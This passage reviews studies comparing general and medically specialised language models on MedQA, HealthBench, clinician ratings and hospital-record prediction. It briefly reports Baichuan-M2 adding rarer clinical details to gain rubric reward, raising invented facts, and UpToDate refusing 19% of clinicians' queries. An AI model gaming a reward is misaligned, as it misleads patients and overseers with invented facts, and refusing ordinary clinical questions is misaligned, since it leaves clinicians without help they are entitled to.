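When both models used simple prompts, GPT-4 was already slightly ahead of Med-PaLM 2. It trailed Med-PaLM 2's best score by five points only because Google had used much more elaborate prompting to get that score, and Medprompt then put GPT-4 ahead with far fewer calls to the model. With a simple prompt, GPT-4-base, a version without the later training that prepared GPT-4 for public use, came within half a point of Med-PaLM 2's best score. That later training seems to have lowered GPT-4's medical score by almost five points, although in finance, training with human feedback probably helped it against BloombergGPT.

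Better prompting explains only part of GPT-4's rise from 81.4% to 90.2%. The first release of GPT-4 scored 81.4%, but *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Medprompt experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version from November 2023. With five random examples, GPT-4 Turbo scored 83.9%, so the newer model probably contributed around 2.5 points and Medprompt a little over six.

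GPT-4 also used medical training data. Google fine-tuned PaLM 2 on MedQA's labelled training questions, and Microsoft put some of the same kind of questions in GPT-4's prompt. The two systems therefore differed both in how they used labelled questions and in their base model. Separating these effects would require fine-tuning GPT-4 on the same questions or running Medprompt on PaLM 2, and neither paper reports such a test.

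Medprompt's benefit depends on the model. *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, tested Medprompt's main parts on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters. The model's best MedQA score, 64.03%, came when it reasoned without examples. Adding examples lowered the score, even when they resembled the question.

MedQA was one of nine multiple-choice datasets in the comparison. The Medprompt paper claims that GPT-4 outperformed all other models on every one, but its table shows a tie with Med-PaLM 2 at 95.2% on professional medicine. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, GPT-4 led by 82.0% to 81.8%, a difference of one question in 500. It won the other seven by between two and seven points. The most convincing win was on MedMCQA, a set of 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, where GPT-4 scored 79.1% and Med-PaLM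 2 scored 72.3%. Google reported the best result from several prompting strategies for each dataset, while Microsoft used the same strategy throughout, which makes GPT-4's seven wins somewhat more impressive.

### Leaked questions and untested long answers

As in finance, GPT-4's pretraining data may have included some of the test questions. Nori and colleagues had earlier looked for signs that GPT-4 had memorised them and found none, and it did about as well on licensing exam questions behind a paywall. They say this cannot rule out leaks. Hiding 20% of the questions from the researchers doesn't rule them out either, since those questions could also have been in the pretraining data.

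Google searched PaLM 2's training text for the test questions and found long matching passages for 12 of the 1,273 MedQA questions, but for 48 of the 100 on medical genetics. Med-PaLM 2 did significantly better on the questions with matches in only one of the nine datasets, MedMCQA. In *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) note that nobody outside OpenAI can run this check on GPT-4, so they call comparisons with it "not straightforward".

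The Medprompt paper also left out the kind of task on which tuning had helped Med-PaLM most. For the 2023 paper on Med-PaLM 2, physicians compared its answers with other physicians' answers to 1,066 health questions from the public. They preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria. For example, they thought its answer better reflected medical consensus in 73% of cases and the physician's in 12%. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant content. They found more of it in the model's answer in 27% of cases and in the physician's in 14%. The length of the answers may have influenced them. On a smaller set of questions, the model's answers had a median length of 794 characters and the physicians' about 338.

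The 2025 paper adds a pilot study with questions that doctors had sent to a consultation service while treating patients. Med-PaLM 2 answered them using a search tool. Specialists preferred its answers to those of generalist physicians 65% of the time, but specialists and generalists both preferred specialists' answers to the model's about 60% of the time.

These ratings did not include GPT-4, and Medprompt's exam scores did not measure long answers, so neither shows whether Med-PaLM 2 or GPT-4 writes them better. Nori and colleagues suggest ways to adapt Medprompt to free text, such as choosing the answer closest in meaning to all the others, but did not test them.

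The Medprompt paper is also more careful about its result than many people who cite it. It says that strong exam scores do not show that GPT-4 with Medprompt works in real healthcare, where tasks are more varied and complex than multiple-choice questions. Better prompting might make the remaining errors harder to spot. The paper does not conclude that fine-tuning is obsolete. It calls fine-tuning an important subject for research and suggests that combining it with prompting could work well.

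### o1-preview without Medprompt

By the spring of 2024, a specialised system again held the MedQA record, narrowly ahead of Medprompt. Google reported a score of 91.1% for Med-Gemini, a newer general model that it had fine-tuned on medical data and given web search. In September, OpenAI released o1-preview, a general model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In the 2024 follow-up, Nori and colleagues gave it the MedQA questions with no examples and no voting, and it scored 96.0%.

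Leaked questions are unlikely to explain all of this. The researchers also used 275 questions from Japan's national medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after o1-preview's training data ended. In Japanese, o1-preview scored 98.2%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. But on one set of clinical knowledge questions, o1-preview scored 93.6%, below the 95.8% for GPT-4 with Medprompt.

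The researchers then added parts of Medprompt to o1-preview. Five solved examples significantly lowered its MedQA score, and examples were neutral or harmful on average across all the datasets. A fuller description of the task helped slightly. Voting among several answers was the only part that improved scores on every dataset, though it multiplied the cost. Across models and methods, answering all of MedQA cost about $5 for 88% accuracy, $50 for 92% and $500 for 96%.

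OpenAI had in effect built Medprompt's most useful part, the chain of thought, into a general model. The solved medical questions, the specialised part, had become unnecessary or even harmful. On exam questions, better general training removed the advantage of specialised prompting within a year.

This applies less to prompts that supply private documents, because better reasoning cannot replace facts a model has never seen. Nori and colleagues describe access to outside information as an essential way to improve models like o1-preview.

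They also thought o1-preview might have reached the highest score MedQA can meaningfully measure. Google researchers had found a small but notable share of questions with wrong official answers, missing information or ambiguous wording. Near that limit, a higher score may come partly from matching the answer key's mistakes, so MedQA can no longer show much about whether specialised training helps.

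## Later medical tests: base models, clinical products and hospital records

Google's paper on Med-PaLM 2 did not compare the model with the general model it was built from, but outside researchers can make that comparison for open-weight models. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Daniel Jeong and colleagues tested seven medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, against the versions of Llama and Mistral they were built from. Developers had further trained at least five of the seven on PubMed articles.

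For each model and set of questions, the researchers tried up to 110 prompts, combining 11 formats with 10 sets of three solved examples. They kept the prompt that scored best on separate validation questions. To judge whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance, they randomly resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. They counted a win only if the middle 95% of these differences lay above zero.

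With three examples in the prompt, the medical models beat their base models in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. Only BioMistral-7B consistently improved on its base, and both it and its base performed poorly. Medical training looked more useful than it was when the researchers gave every model the same prompt and skipped the statistical test.

The extended study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, added three more medical models and eight datasets built from patients' notes. The tasks on these notes included deciding whether a patient has diabetes and what an abbreviation stands for. The medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons on notes, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. The researchers also fine-tuned each medical model and its general counterpart on the training questions for each task. After fine-tuning, the medical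 models were an average of 1.6% more accurate than their counterparts on medical knowledge questions, but not significantly better on notes.

Clinical notes are full of shorthand and grammatical errors, so training a model on more journal articles may not help it understand the notes. The base models' original pretraining may also have included many of the same articles, though their developers disclose too little to check. The two studies are strong evidence against continued pretraining on public biomedical text, but they provide less evidence about newer methods or training on private records.

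### Newer medical models

A larger test in May 2026 pointed the other way. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 public benchmarks. Software can check the answers on some benchmarks, while language models judge the open-ended answers on others. The results are win rates, which measure how often a model beats the others, so a lead of 0.05 does not mean five more correct answers in a hundred.

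| Base model | Medical version | Base's win rate | Medical version's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B 1.5 | 0.321 | 0.376 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

These figures cover only the checkable tasks. The three MedGemma results are the clearest gains. Baichuan-M2, unlike its base model, had also been trained to reason before answering, so its gain may have little to do with medicine. For a sixth medical model, AntAngelMed, the paper's text reports a rise from the base model's 0.517 to 0.552, but one of its tables shows a rise from 0.487 to 0.489.

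Baichuan-M3 is the most informative case because its base, which Warner and colleagues identify as Qwen3-235B Thinking, was already one of the best open-weight models. The medical version scored slightly lower than its base on checkable tasks but higher on open-ended ones, by 0.568 to 0.516. It was also noticeably cheaper to run, because Qwen3 wrote much longer chains of thought.

General frontier models still led both rankings. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on checkable tasks with 0.663, and GPT-5.2 came first on open-ended tasks with 0.639. But Baichuan-M3 came third on open-ended tasks, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

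Baichuan-M3's training differed greatly from that of the models Jeong's team tested. The Baichuan-M3 Team (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, describe reinforcement learning in which the model questions simulated patients, who volunteer little, and gives health advice. A language model checks each response against a list of criteria. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the response should contain and negative for something it should not. The reward is:

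R = (sum of weights of criteria met − sum of all negative weights) / (sum of all weights, ignoring signs)

Suppose a response earns 5 points for asking when a chest pain began and 3 for advising an ECG, and loses 8 for recommending a drug to which the patient is allergic. A response that does the first two and avoids the drug scores (8 + 8) / 16 = 1. If it also recommends the drug, it scores (0 + 8) / 16 = 0.5, the same as a response that meets none of the criteria.

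The developers had relied mainly on such rewards to train Baichuan-M2. They found that once the model met the common criteria, training pushed it to add rarer clinical details for small gains in reward, which increased the risk of invented facts. For M3 they added a second checker that splits a response into separate claims and searches medical sources for evidence on each.

This kind of training teaches a model how to conduct a consultation and what a good reply contains, which it would not learn well from PubMed articles. Baichuan-M3's results fit this explanation. Similarly, Med-PaLM's tuning improved its long answers but not its exam scores.

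Newer training may not be the only reason for the disagreement with Jeong's team. Warner and colleagues used one prompt per benchmark for all models and gave no margins of error for their paired results, the same shortcuts that had made medical training look better in the earlier study. Baichuan-M3's training also resembled its test. A language model judged its answers in both, and the training, like OpenAI's HealthBench, one of the open-ended benchmarks, used lists of weighted criteria. Some of its lead may therefore be skill at satisfying such judges. Testing MedGemma and Baichuan-M3 with the procedure Jeong's team used would show how much of the improvement is real.

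### OpenEvidence and UpToDate against frontier models

Doctors usually choose between finished products, not between a medical model and its base. OpenEvidence uses a language model to answer clinical questions and cites medical literature. Its maker estimates that 40% of US physicians use it. UpToDate Expert AI is a similar tool from the publisher of a widely used medical reference work. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared both tools with general models. *Nature Medicine* published a heavily revised version in June 2026, with newer models and a new test.

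The published study used 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench prompts and 100 real queries. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all with web search, scored between 90.2% and 97.4% on MedQA, compared with 88.4% and 89.6% for the clinical tools. Claude answered only three more questions correctly than the better clinical tool. The general models also scored higher on HealthBench.

Clinicians at the NYU Langone hospital system had entered the real queries into its in-house version of GPT during their work. Twelve clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three of them rated each answer. According to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Medicine* published with the study, the average scores were 3.62 for Gemini, 3.54 for GPT, 3.52 for Claude, 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. Google's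 free AI search summaries scored 3.27, about the same as the two clinical products.

All 12 clinicians ranked the frontier models above the clinical tools overall, although the clinicians often gave the same answer slightly different marks. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they produced harmful content or invented facts. UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, while the frontier models refused 1% to 3%. If the clinicians gave refusals the lowest marks, the refusals alone could account for UpToDate's lower average.

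OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with an average of 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. The raters' written comments suggest that omissions were also a problem. In comments on low-scoring answers, the researchers counted 12 complaints that OpenEvidence had left out safety-critical information, compared with 10 for the three frontier models together. The comments were optional and the categories were devised afterwards, so these counts are only a rough guide.

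OpenEvidence and UpToDate do not disclose their base models, so the study ranks products and cannot isolate the effect of medical specialisation.

### The reviewers' and companies' objections

The first version of the study had no clinicians' ratings, and one reviewer thought its flaws were too deep to fix with incremental revisions. An OpenAI model graded the answers on HealthBench, which OpenAI had created, and another OpenAI model was among the top scorers. The researchers replaced the single grader with a majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. That reduced the bias towards OpenAI, but the graders were now the same frontier models the study was testing. The reviewer argued that the clinicians' ratings should be the main evidence and HealthBench only a supplement, and the researchers agreed.

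The ratings also addressed the objection that frontier models might have seen the public test questions in training, because the hospital's 100 queries had never been public. The researchers could not resolve a complaint about differences in how they accessed the systems. They sent questions to the frontier models through programming interfaces but typed them into the clinical tools' websites by hand, because those tools had no public programming interface. Hidden instructions or length limits on the websites could have affected the answers. The reviewer suggested matching the length or format of answers, but the researchers declined because presentation is part of what clinicians get from a product.

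The reviewer also thought the paper went too far in suggesting that specialisation does not help. In response, the researchers limited their conclusion to "particular tasks" and dropped a prediction that the distinction between clinical and general models might become artificial.

The product makers criticised the study, Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. It objected to the use of public test questions and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, who led the research, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. UpToDate criticised the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for judging answers and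 the small sample, which others could not reproduce because the full set of queries was not public.

The complaint about public questions is partly valid for MedQA and HealthBench, but not for the clinicians' ratings. Spichak interviewed two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, who found the ratings the most compelling part of the study. Ghassemi added that raters may favour frontier models because those models write more fluently.

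### Two tests that clinical products won

Within days of the *Nature Medicine* publication, OpenEvidence was collecting data for a study with the opposite result. It emailed 12,000 US physicians, of whom 149 completed the survey. They compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them. The 620 main questions came from OpenEvidence's users. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, report each system's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of its comparisons:

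| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Quality of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

The results call for caution because OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians. But none of the researchers works for the company, and they fixed the analysis in advance and released the questions, answers and ratings. Familiarity with the product explains only part of its lead on accuracy, which was 33.8 points among physicians with an OpenEvidence account and 22.6 among those without one. Answer length does not explain the result, because OpenEvidence also came out ahead when its answer was shorter.

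The choice of questions may matter more. The NYU queries came from people using a general model, while these questions came from people using OpenEvidence, and clinicians may take different problems to each. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. A test built from the questions of either product's users may favour that product.

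This cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, by 14.1 points, when Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with 187 HealthBench questions. The frontier models had won on questions from the same collection in the *Nature Medicine* study, but in that study AI judges scored each answer against fixed criteria, while Feng and colleagues had physicians compare two answers directly. AI judges also generally chose OpenEvidence as the best system when they compared the pairs from Feng and colleagues' main test, so the scoring method may matter more than whether the judge is human. OpenEvidence may also have improved between the two studies, or worked better through the programming interface that Feng and colleagues used. Healthtech Analytics reports that the company has since announced a new default model, so neither study necessarily describes the current product.

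A Chinese-language test gives clinical products some further support. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems, but not Claude or Gemini. Every system correctly answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions on medical guidelines. On longer tasks, the two medical systems did best overall. Baichuan-M4, a successor to M3, led with 0.658 of the available points when the task stated the clinical problem. When the systems had to find the problem in a laboratory report, OpenEvidence led with 0.447, and the best general model, Kimi-K3, scored 0.345.

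Some of those points were for naming a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt had not asked for one. This favours products designed to cite evidence. OpenEvidence also had the highest score for applying evidence to the patient, 0.702, so citations were not its only strength. But it came seventh of ten on tasks where the problem was given, which is another reason not to rank medical systems by a single score.

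### Predicting what happens in a hospital

Exam questions and most clinicians' queries have answers in published medical literature. But many decisions in running a hospital depend on patterns in its own records, for example when staff need to predict which patients are likely to return soon after discharge. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2025), Jiang and colleagues at NYU argued that general models do poorly on such tasks. Oermann worked on both this paper and the *Nature Medicine* study, which cites it as an opposing view.

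Jiang and colleagues trained a family of models called Lang1 from scratch, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters. The training text combined 80 billion tokens from NYU Langone's patient records with 627 billion tokens from the internet. They then built a test from 668,331 clinical notes, with five tasks:

- predicting whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days
- predicting whether a patient will die within 30 days
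- predicting how long a patient will stay
- identifying a patient's other illnesses for the hospital's coding system
- predicting whether an insurer will deny a claim

The models were scored by AUROC. For a yes-or-no outcome such as readmission, this is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who is readmitted than to a randomly chosen patient who is not. Random guessing scores 50%. Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models scored between 36.6% and 71.7% on four of the five tasks, and did better only at predicting death.

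Fine-tuning on labelled hospital records changed the ranking. The 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1 then beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64% to 6.75%, and general models without fine-tuning up to 671 times its size by 1.66% to 23.66%.

The comparison between fine-tuned models is more informative, because those models had all learned from labelled examples of the task. It suggests that pretraining on patient records gave Lang1 a further advantage, though the models also differed in other ways. General models without fine-tuning had not been trained on those examples, so Lang1 had the same kind of advantage over them that Bridgewater's labels gave Qwen.

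These results are compatible with those of Jeong's team, in which the medical models often did worse than their base models on clinical notes. Most of those models had been trained on journal articles, whereas Lang1 had been trained on clinical notes. Journal articles can explain why patients with heart failure return to hospital, but they contain little about how a hospital's staff record cases or which claims insurers reject. Lang1 also performed well on records from another health system, so some of what it learned applied elsewhere.
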